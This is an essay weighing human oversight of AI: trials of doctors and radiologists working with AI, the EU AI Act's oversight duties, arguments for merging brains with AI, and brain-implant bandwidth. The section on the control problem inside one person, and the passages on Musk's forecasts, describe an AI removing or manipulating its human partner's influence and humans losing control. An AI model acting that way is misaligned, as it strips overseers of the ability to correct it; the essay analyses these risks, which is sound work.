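In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. People working with AI did, however, do better than people working alone.

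Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the pair 69%. People who know birds can tell when the AI's answer looks wrong, but those who are barely better than a coin toss at spotting fake reviews have no good way to decide when to overrule it.

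The experiments also showed losses in tasks where people made decisions, and better results in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. Few of the experiments involved creative work, so that difference is less certain. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

Later trials with language models fit the same pattern. Sánchez describes one in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial, doctors using a version of GPT-4 that researchers had set up for collaboration did much better than without AI, but still scored slightly lower on average than the model.

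These results weaken the case for using human reviewers to improve accuracy. They are less decisive about safety, because an average over hundreds of ordinary cases gives little weight to a rare disaster. A reviewer who makes a few routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevent a disaster. But they would have to recognise it first, and people who perform worse than the machine on ordinary cases may not be much better at recognising a potential disaster.

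### Keeping the person's judgement independent

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a designer can aim for a high level of both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically while the user frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to take it.

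The camera shows that the combination is possible. But its user can look at the photograph and take another, an advantage that many machines lack. A radiologist, by contrast, may not learn for two years that a scan they cleared showed a cancer. Shneiderman's argument is about design and rests on examples, so it has to be tested on particular designs.

One such design shows the original data beside the machine's interpretation. In MASAI, radiologists could read the plain image before adding the marks. The overall result is encouraging, but the trial did not compare this order with any other, and the risk score was visible throughout. Showing the original data can't reveal anything the sensor or software removed earlier, so a clinic would also have to keep the unprocessed recording.

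Another approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US doctors and a collaborative version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources alone, 82% when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

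That counts against judging first, at least when the AI is good. The model alone averaged 87%, so doctors who were more influenced by it would tend to score higher. But the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, and a doctor's own first opinion is most valuable when the advice is wrong. Judging first also leaves a record. After the doctors consulted the AI, their scores rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that kept such records could find out whether its software was improving decisions.

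The trial also found that doctors' opinions could influence the model. When doctors gave their opinion first, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A doctor who types in a theory and receives agreement may think they have a second opinion when the model has mostly repeated their own. To get two independent judgements, the doctor and the model must each answer before seeing the other's response.

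Radiologists in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, worked in this way. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two of them read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it, but the AI could not clear a scan that a radiologist had flagged. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI was no worse for detecting cancer. That arrangement saves work. Keeping both radiologists does not, but it preserves more independence. Hospitals with too few radiologists have the strongest reason to buy the software, but they will find the safer version hardest to staff.

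Warnings about particular answers may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a real gain from a simple measure, but the doctors now rely on three more AI models, and the light will be green for a wrong answer if all the models share the misconception behind it.

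Regular practice without the aid is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and the evidence for it is mixed. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If detection fell because they lost skill or attention, that much practice did not prevent the loss. The Norwegian results suggest that a longer break might work better, though nobody assigned doctors to different amounts of practice in either study. Unaided days also gave Budzyń and colleagues the data that revealed the decline. A clinic that used the software every day would not have had that data.

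### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, turns several of these ideas into legal duties. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

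The law covers skill and the power to overrule fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and in most cases requires no evidence beyond what the system provides. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions in policing and border control.

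Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan knew that AI advice could be wrong, but planted errors still lowered their scores. A maker that wanted to do more than warn people could test its product with planted errors before selling it and publish how many typical users caught.

Under the original timetable, Article 14 applies from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of the mammography and colonoscopy software that hospitals already use.

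## The argument for merging with AI

The AI Act tries to give people enough training and authority to check machines that work faster than they do. Supporters of merger expect this to fail once machines become far more capable than the people checking them. They would instead raise people's abilities by joining the brain to AI.

### Five premises and who holds them

Supporters seldom set the argument out in full, but it needs all of these premises:

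1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. People who fall far behind AI will lose control of their future.
3. With a close enough coupling, people gain whatever abilities AI gains.
4. The coupled system goes on pursuing human aims.
5. Engineers can build the coupling before people lose control.

The best-known advocates don't all accept the whole list. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the early proposals. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that people could keep up with AI by uploading, which means copying the information in a brain to a computer and running the mind there. But he expected uploading to arrive after human-level AI, and thought uploads would be weaker than AI unless they became radically non-human. Ray Kurzweil expected people to start with brain-computer interfaces, then add microscopic robots inside the brain,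 and finally upload themselves.

Elon Musk said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. Neuralink, the company he founded in 2016, makes brain implants.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word more loosely in his 2017 essay "The Merge". He thought the merge had already started and pointed to phones, social media and search engines, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). This definition removes the worry about building the coupling in time, but it includes devices that don't give their owners the abilities of the software they run. Someone who copies a chess engine's moves, for example, wins games without becoming a better player. Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, objects that many people are growing used to a push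 to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

### Falling behind and losing control

The claim that AI will surpass unaided people now needs little defence. Chess engines outplay world champions, and OpenAI's unreleased model solved or made progress on hundreds of mathematical problems. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. It would be hard to tell whether he was right, because there is no unit for adding up intelligence. But a smaller advantage would be enough for the argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that, other things being equal, a machine that thought only twice as fast as any person would beat people at timed intellectual tasks.

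It is less obvious that people who fall behind must lose control. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a hopeful view, based on the economist Robin Hanson's work, in which people live like pensioners. Younger workers could band together and take pensioners' savings, but they don't, and the law protects pensioners even though they no longer produce anything. AI systems might similarly let humanity retire and keep its wealth, if upholding the law also served their own goals.

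Against this, they cite the decline of working horses in Britain, from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The number fell because the wage at which a horse could compete with an engine no longer covered its feed. Capable machines could also respect people's property rights while persuading them to make one bad trade after another.

The comparison with horses is too harsh, because horses, unlike pensioners, never had property rights. The harder problem is enforcing those rights. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that people could not police very capable machines by themselves and would need other machines that reliably respected human values. If engineers could build those, people would have much less reason to merge with AI.

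### How much of the pair is human

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis objected that merging would be pointless, because a computer could have far more processing power than a brain. He argued that the biological part would be insignificant and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil made the same point about connecting brains directly to computers. He supported the idea, but thought it would keep people level with AI for only a couple more decades.

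Suppose a brain and its attached machine start out equal in power, and the machine's power doubles every year. After ten years, the brain supplies about 0.1% of their combined power.

The human part of a merged system could do a small share of the processing and still have a large share of the control. A thermostat uses almost no energy, but it controls when the boiler runs. The dilution objection is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why the human part couldn't go on setting the goals.

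Part of the explanation is speed. The writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction with a computer. A person with an implant could probably do nothing that they couldn't also do, more slowly, at a keyboard. If the implant makes someone twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. More generally, if AI keeps doubling in capability at a steady rate, a fixed gain buys this much time:

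extra time = doubling time × log₂(F)

Here F is how many times more capable the implant makes the person. If AI's capability doubles every year, an eightfold gain offsets three years of AI progress. To offset Kurzweil's two decades, F would have to be about a million. Real progress is unlikely to be this regular, but if AI keeps improving, it will eventually overtake any one-off gain.

Supporters therefore need the person's gain to grow along with the AI, which could happen if the machine part did a growing share of the thinking. But niplav notes that once AI passes human ability at most of a task, the person becomes the bottleneck. Gwern made the same argument about human reviewers, and connecting the reviewer's brain more closely to the machine only reduces the delay. A merged pair that waits for its human part will lose to an AI without one, and it can keep up only by leaving the person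 out of most of its decisions. How soon people face that choice depends partly on how much information can pass between a brain and a machine.

### Musk's third layer

Musk uses his picture of merger to explain how a person could remain in charge of, or at least united with, a much larger machine. Tim Urban, a blogger, described it in a 2017 article on Neuralink that niplav quotes. The limbic system, a group of older brain structures, produces urges such as hunger, while the cortex does most of the deliberate thinking. AI would become a third layer, which Musk told Urban is "not some thing that you offload to, it's you."

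Urban explained that a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't blame their limbic system. Similarly, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves. If the AI layer disagreed with a plan, they would experience an inner debate, much as people do when part of them wants to work and part wants to procrastinate.

The comparison is attractive because the cleverer part of the brain has not replaced the simpler one. People use their cortex to plan careers and build cities, but they still spend much of their effort on food, comfort and company.

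niplav calls the comparison "leaky". When someone struggles against an urge to procrastinate, the limbic system is not a more intelligent opponent with goals of its own. An AI layer whose goals differed from the person's would be exactly that.

A supporter could reply that the AI corresponds to the cortex and the person to the limbic system. But the cortex and the limbic system develop together in one body and neither can live without the other, whereas a company would train the AI separately and could run it without the person. The cortex also doesn't always serve the limbic system. People who take an appetite-suppressing drug are using their reasoning to weaken an urge they would rather not have. A far more capable third layer could adjust the wishes of the person beneath it in the same way.

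Urban's account is also about how merger would feel, which doesn't reliably show who is in control. A doctor who reads a suggestion on a screen knows it came from a machine, but someone who experiences the machine's suggestions as their own thoughts has less reason to check them. This doesn't settle whether the machine would be part of the person's mind.

### The control problem inside one person

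niplav looked for a clear explanation of what merging would involve, found none, and worked through some possibilities. An AI could describe possible outcomes to a person, read from their brain how desirable each one seemed, and search for ways to bring about the best. People with implants could take over the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave the short-term steps to the machine. Or the person could simply have the power to override whatever the AI chose.

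Suppose an investor's AI layer is built to maximise her profits, and she considers overriding it to give the money away. That would reduce the profits, so a plan that stops her from interfering scores higher than one that lets her decide. niplav concludes that an AI with different goals from its human partner has an incentive to remove that person's influence. The same problem exists when the AI runs on a separate computer, but an implant that can write to the brain would give the AI a much more direct way to change the investor's mind. niplav suspects that people are better at resisting manipulation through speech, which they have always faced from one another, than manipulation of their neurons.

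A device that only reads from the brain avoids this danger. The person would still learn the AI's conclusions through their eyes and ears, so the coupling would be much looser than the one Musk described.

niplav's argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can, and current systems may not work that way. Merger would be much safer with an AI that had no such drive or already shared the person's aims. But engineers would have to establish this before connecting it to anyone, and they face the same task with an AI that stays outside the head. The premise that the coupled system keeps human aims therefore takes for granted a solution to the problem that supporters want merger to solve.

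Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a possible way around this. If an artificial extension used the same basic architecture as the brain and joined it gradually, the person might stay roughly human and keep their original values. That is a reasonable hope, but such an extension would be very different from the AI that companies now sell, so the person could no longer count on gaining whatever that AI gained.

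### Whether engineers can build it in time

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down and used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The device restores an ability that most people already have and doesn't give him any of an AI's abilities, although Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain".

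Altman's company, Merge Labs, wants to reach much more of the brain. It announced itself on January 15, 2026, with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. Its hiring page describes its long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The company plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, without putting implants into brain tissue.

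Merge Labs' founders described their first line of research in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Today's most ambitious implants go only a few millimetres into the brain, and their electrodes detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and resolve details about a tenth of a millimetre across. That is too coarse to follow single neurons well, so the company hopes to add proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Researchers are also studying how to alter brain activity with ultrasound, which a device would need to do to send information back to the brain.

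An early version might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain. That would spare the brain tissue, but surgeons would presumably still have to open the skull. A later version might sit outside the head.

Most of this technology isn't yet ready to use in a mainstream medical device. The founders won't discuss how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory's reporter, who had introduced Altman to one of the other founders, presumes they would use gene therapy. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

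Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take "many years", and the company has said it thinks in decades. If Musk's five-year guess about AI is even roughly right, merger will come too late to stop people from falling behind. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI to accelerate the bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering, which could shorten the schedule. But in the meantime people would depend on very capable AI they had not merged with, and would need some other way to control it.

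Merge Labs could succeed as a business without supporting the merger argument. Blania told Core Memory that a device of this kind is as important as AGI because it would help people imagine, create and understand more. That would be a reason to enhance people even if they can't keep pace with machines. The company will start with medical trials, as its rivals have done.

OpenAI also expects AI to interpret what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". An AI would then come between a person's thought and the resulting action, even before anyone tried to merge the person with the AI. OpenAI could benefit from an easier way to use its products, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, is also a founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity. Both interests are reasons to want independent tests of any claim that the device increases people's agency, though neither makes the research unsound.

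### Three different uses for a brain implant

Much of the disagreement about brain-computer interfaces comes from treating several uses as one. niplav adopts another writer's classification, which separates enhancement, merger and "alignment aid", which means helping researchers give AI the right goals.

Enhancement would improve a person's own thinking. A device might let someone look up a fact mid-conversation, or hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of about seven. People might even send each other complicated ideas without explaining them. These abilities would be useful even if no one kept up with AI, but they would help researchers who make AI more powerful as much as those who try to make it safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the same concern about enhancement in general, since people who are better at solving problems are also better at inventing dangerous technologies.

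To aid alignment, researchers would use brain signals to teach an AI what people value. Volunteers might consider a series of outcomes while a device recorded their reactions, and the AI would learn from both the recordings and what the volunteers said. A person with an implant might also be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and object to a step before the AI acted on it.

This proposal requires much less than merger. A limited number of volunteers could provide the recordings through a read-only device, and they would remain separate from the machine. Its weakness is that the brain probably doesn't store a tidy list of ultimate values for a device to read. A volunteer's reaction also depends on how someone describes the outcome. A volunteer who hears only that a plan cures a disease will react warmly, whatever else the plan would do.

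niplav came away somewhat more hopeful about BCIs, raising the estimated value of research on them by a factor of about 1.5. But niplav still preferred research on how to interpret neural networks, since a BCI mostly speeds up what people can already do. niplav also found it worrying that someone had founded a whole company on merger without explaining how it would succeed.

### Why uploading ranked above implants

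Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging with machines among the most promising responses to AI risk in the medium term, but not in the long term, for which they preferred AI that learns human values or has a human-like design. They thought mind uploading was the most promising way to enhance people.

Their main reason was that a program is easier to work with than an organ. Researchers could record everything relevant in an uploaded brain, at any level of detail, and change any part of it without surgery. They could try a modification on a copy and restore the original if it went wrong. An upload could also move to faster hardware, while the speed of living tissue would still limit a person with an implant.

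Speed matters for oversight because a reviewer who thinks as fast as the machine has time to check its work. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest uploading a research team and running it much faster than everyone else. At 100 times normal speed, the team could do nearly two years of AI safety work in a week. That speed would also give the team enormous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

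The timing problem with Merge Labs' device also applies to uploading, and may be worse there. Yudkowsky compared uploading to upgrading a living bird until it could carry passengers, which is much harder than learning how flight works and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead compared it to copying a sturdy house, which is easier than designing one for someone who knows no architecture. Copying avoids the need to understand intelligence, but companies have since built very capable AI without fully understanding how it works either, so this advantage is now smaller.

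Even if uploads came first, AI could still overtake them because brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. Anyone who seized the computer running an upload could replace that person with a copy loyal to the attacker. Employers might also prefer workers who didn't mind being copied or deleted, which could gradually change what most uploads valued. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that uploads might help control unsafe AI until people could build safe AI. This goal is more modest and more plausible than keeping pace with AI indefinitely.

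### Implants compared with lab-grown brain tissue

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses a model to estimate how far implants could raise someone's intelligence before their decisions stopped being their own. It compares implants with organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and with a hybrid of the two.

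Kitamura assumes that any thinking which makes a person's consent valid must happen in that person's brain. An attached computer can be as large as anyone likes, but the brain still has to handle whatever passes between them. If Φ is the brain's natural capacity, then:

capacity for genuine consent ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The function g rises with the brain's capacity and with how much information the brain exchanges with the machine. Since that exchange can't exceed Φ, the limit stays fixed however powerful the machine becomes. For example, a person might be able to properly consider 50 of the 1,000 decisions their machine makes each day. A better machine might make 10,000, but the person could still properly consider only 50.

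In Kitamura's scenario, AI improves exponentially. Once it passes the most that implants can support, only organoids or the hybrid can keep up. Kitamura treats added tissue as part of the user's brain, so adding tissue raises the limit on consent. But Kitamura also assumes that more tissue puts the person's identity at greater risk, and so favours the hybrid, which needs less tissue than organoids alone for the same total capacity.

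The paper contains no data, and its conclusions follow from its assumptions. The argument for a limit on implants is persuasive because it needs only the modest assumption that a brain can handle a finite amount of information. The argument that organoids have an advantage is much less persuasive, because new tissue would also have to exchange information with the original brain, and would escape the limit only because Kitamura counts it as part of the person.

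The tissue would also have to grow extremely fast. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. If capacity rose in proportion to weight and AI doubled in capability every year, someone who relied on tissue alone would need more than a tonne of it after ten years to keep up. The hybrid would need less tissue to match the AI's total capacity, but that tissue would have to grow just as fast for the person to keep genuinely consenting to a growing number of decisions.

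### Musk's position in 2026

Musk no longer expects people to stay in control. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human intelligence could eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence. He said it would be "foolish" to assume that people could keep control if there were a million times more machine than biological intelligence. In July, The Economist asked him whether humans would still be in charge in ten years, and he said it was "unlikely", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. He compared people to chimpanzees and described his philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride."

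De Garis's objection starts from the same imbalance between biological and machine intelligence as these forecasts, and an implant does not change that imbalance. This is a reply to supporters of merger who might say that the forecasts apply only to people who haven't merged.

Musk's proposal to Patel was to give AI the right values. The mission of his AI company, xAI, is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with that mission would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that an AI might make something more interesting than people out of the same atoms. He also pointed out that scientists under the Nazi and Soviet governments made real discoveries, so being good at finding the truth doesn't guarantee good aims. Musk accepted that his plan offered only probabilities.

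When Patel observed that humans don't try to increase the number of chimpanzees, Musk answered that humans have at least set aside protected areas for them. Chimpanzees in a reserve may live well, but they have no say over its boundaries. Musk's example suggests that even if his approach succeeded, people might live well but would not be in control.

Musk had long warned that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, a term taken from the small program that starts a computer's main software. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported a further change in his views. He now said that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about AI safety.

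## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine

Musk's case for brain implants starts from the claim that people can't get their thoughts out through their fingers fast enough to work alongside AI, which he has called a "bandwidth problem". In October 2026 he wrote that the output of Telepathy, Neuralink's first product, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). Faster output would help people keep up only if they form thoughts faster than they can express them. The available measurements suggest that most people already type or talk nearly as fast as they think.

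### Measuring an information rate

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 10 bits can pick out one of 1,024 and 20 bits can pick out one of about a million. A predictable choice carries less information. Someone who has just read a "q" in an English text learns almost nothing from the "u" that follows.

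To measure how well people could control a cursor with an implant, Pandarinath and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used a grid of 36 squares. One square lit up at random, the participant tried to select it, and another lit up, for two minutes. They calculated the rate like this:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time in seconds

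N is the number of squares. The formula uses N − 1 because on a real keyboard one key would have to be "delete". Each error cancels a correct selection, since a person who types a wrong letter has to make another selection to delete it. Suppose a user choosing among 36 squares makes 80 selections in two minutes and gets five wrong. Log₂(35) is about 5.13, so the rate is 5.13 × (75 − 5) / 120, or about 3 bits a second.

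The calculation is different for text because some letters are much easier to predict than others. English carries only about 1 bit per character for a reader who takes the preceding text into account.

In late October 2026 Neuralink reported that one participant in its trial for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *«Телепатия»* (2026) that the system chose from 125,000 words and was wrong 5.8% of the time. At five characters a word, 75 words a minute is 375 characters a minute, or roughly 6 bits a second. Subtracting the wrong words from the correct ones, as the grid formula does, lowers the rate to about 5.5 bits a second.

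Bit rates measured on a grid can't be compared directly with bit rates measured on text. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several of Neuralink's cursor users have passed 10 bits a second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. On a 36-square grid, 10 bits a second means about two selections a second. A user who picked letters at that pace would convey about 2 bits a second, because each letter of an English message carries about 1 bit. So the speech implant conveys English about three times as fast, although its reported bit rate is lower.

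### Implants, speech and language models

Academic teams have tested speech implants for much longer. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used one from the University of California, Davis, and the BrainGate research consortium for more than 248 hours of conversation. He averaged 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*. His speed and error rate were both less than half those of Neuralink's participant, and his results cover months of use rather than a first week.

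NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, which describes results published in June 2026, reports that Harrell could also rate the accuracy of each sentence and correct it with a cursor. A listener can't tell whether a fluent synthetic sentence is what the speaker meant, so the speaker needs a way to catch errors.

Another BrainGate device detects attempts to move the fingers and works out which keys the person means to press. One user with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

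The table converts these speeds to bits at five characters per word and one bit per character, ignoring errors. For the language model, it uses a speed of 75 words a second, which is ordinary for a commercial service.

| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one user | 75 | 6.3 |
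| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Language model | 4,500 | 375 |

The model writes 60 times as fast as Neuralink's participant. It also writes 28 times as fast as a presenter talks, so a person would need 28 hours to listen to what it writes in one hour. A faster way to send instructions would not shorten that time.

Published estimates for speech itself range from 13 to 39 bits a second, depending mainly on how much context they take into account. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found an average of about 39 across 17 languages. They calculated this from syllables, which carry 5 to 8 bits each, depending on the language.

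Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, instead used a language model to measure how surprising each word was, given roughly the previous half minute of conversation. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, for example, but it is easy to predict in a sentence about why people should eat more fish. Across about 660,000 words of English conversation, the average was about 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second. At 4 bits a word, Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to 5 bits a second, close to the estimate from characters.

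### The ten-bit limit

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think speech and typing are slow because thinking is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they collected measurements from almost a century of research and competitions and concluded that people act, perceive and remember at about 10 bits a second.

They counted how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder than usual, the text stays the same, so the extra force adds no information.

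Typing speed might only reflect how fast fingers move, but blindfolded speedcubing separates taking information in from acting on it. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands aren't holding them back.

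Memory contests gave similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Another, who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, took in about 5.

The senses take in far more information than a person's actions convey. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and that the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the rate for actions. Zheng and Meister don't know why the gap is so large.

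Estimates of the optic nerve's capacity vary widely. Zheng and Meister put it at up to 100 million bits a second, while *The restless brain*, an earlier review, puts it at only a million. But even the lower estimate is 100,000 times 10 bits a second.

The figure of 10 is also rough. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second to 50, with reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. It includes Coupé and colleagues' estimate of 39 for speech, which Bergey and DeDeo's method would cut to a third. The estimate for reading might fall similarly if it took more account of context. Even a person who thought at 50 bits a second would be far slower than the language model in the table.

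### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* tries to put a number on bodily control. Paradromics makes implants that record large amounts of brain data, so it has an interest in the answer. It counts 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

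14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This estimate treats every posture as equally likely at every moment. But an elbow bent now will almost certainly be bent by nearly the same amount a tenth of a second later, just as a "u" almost always follows a "q". The true figure must be much lower, though it could still be well above 10.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) also uses the Rubik's cube to explain how someone can move in such complicated ways while making few decisions. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn only a few times a second. Practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism determine the rest of the movement. A paralysed person who wants to move a robotic arm naturally may therefore need an implant that conveys far more than 10 bits a second, even if they decide where to move it no faster than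 anyone else.

Hardware can already carry more information than a person's decisions require. Researchers who tested Paradromics' implant in sheep played rapid sequences of tones and identified them from activity in the part of the brain that handles sound. *SONIC* reports that they read out more than 200 bits a second. The researchers chose the tones and the sheep only had to hear them, so the experiment measured how much the implant can carry rather than how much its wearer has to communicate.

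People might still have a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their hands or voice. Jiang accepts this possibility because all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. An implant that reads more of the brain could test it.

Reading more brain signals would also raise the question of which ones the person wants to express. Someone answering a rude email may think of an insult, reject it and settle on a polite sentence, and a sensitive enough decoder could pick up both. Jiang therefore separates how much an interface can record, how much of that software can decode, and how much the user can select and confirm as their own. Better electrodes help with recording and decoding, but the user still has to confirm the words, and could do so faster only by letting some through unchecked.

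### When a faster cable helps

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he had, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. If a person both forms thoughts and types at 10 bits a second, a cable that could carry 1,000 bits a second would leave 99% of its capacity unused.

An implant can do much more for someone who can't speak or type. Harrell's implant restored his ability to converse, at a speed a healthy typist would find slow, and doubling that speed would be a real improvement for him. But even an implant that reached 160 words a minute, the rate of a clear spoken presentation, would give an able-bodied person little beyond the ability to communicate silently and hands-free.

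Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit. Kitamura's model of merger assumed that the brain can properly consider only a fixed amount of information, however powerful the attached machine. Zheng and Meister's estimate is evidence that such a limit exists and is low, but it does not prove that the limit is permanent, since nobody knows what causes it.

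Output could also exceed the speed of speech if software filled in most of the content. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person saying "sip beer" to a robot that works out the necessary movements. Neuralink has already let an implant user hand tasks to Grok, Musk's AI, in much the same way. The person then sends a few bits and the machine supplies the rest, so the speed of the output is a poor measure of how much of it the person decided.

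### Sending images into the brain

Information can also pass from a machine to the brain, and sight is the most demanding test because the eye normally supplies so much information. Zheng and Meister were pessimistic about retinal implants because, they wrote, everyone who had received one was still legally blind after decades of work on the technology. They suggested that a computer describe the scene aloud instead, since people extract only about 10 bits a second from what they see.

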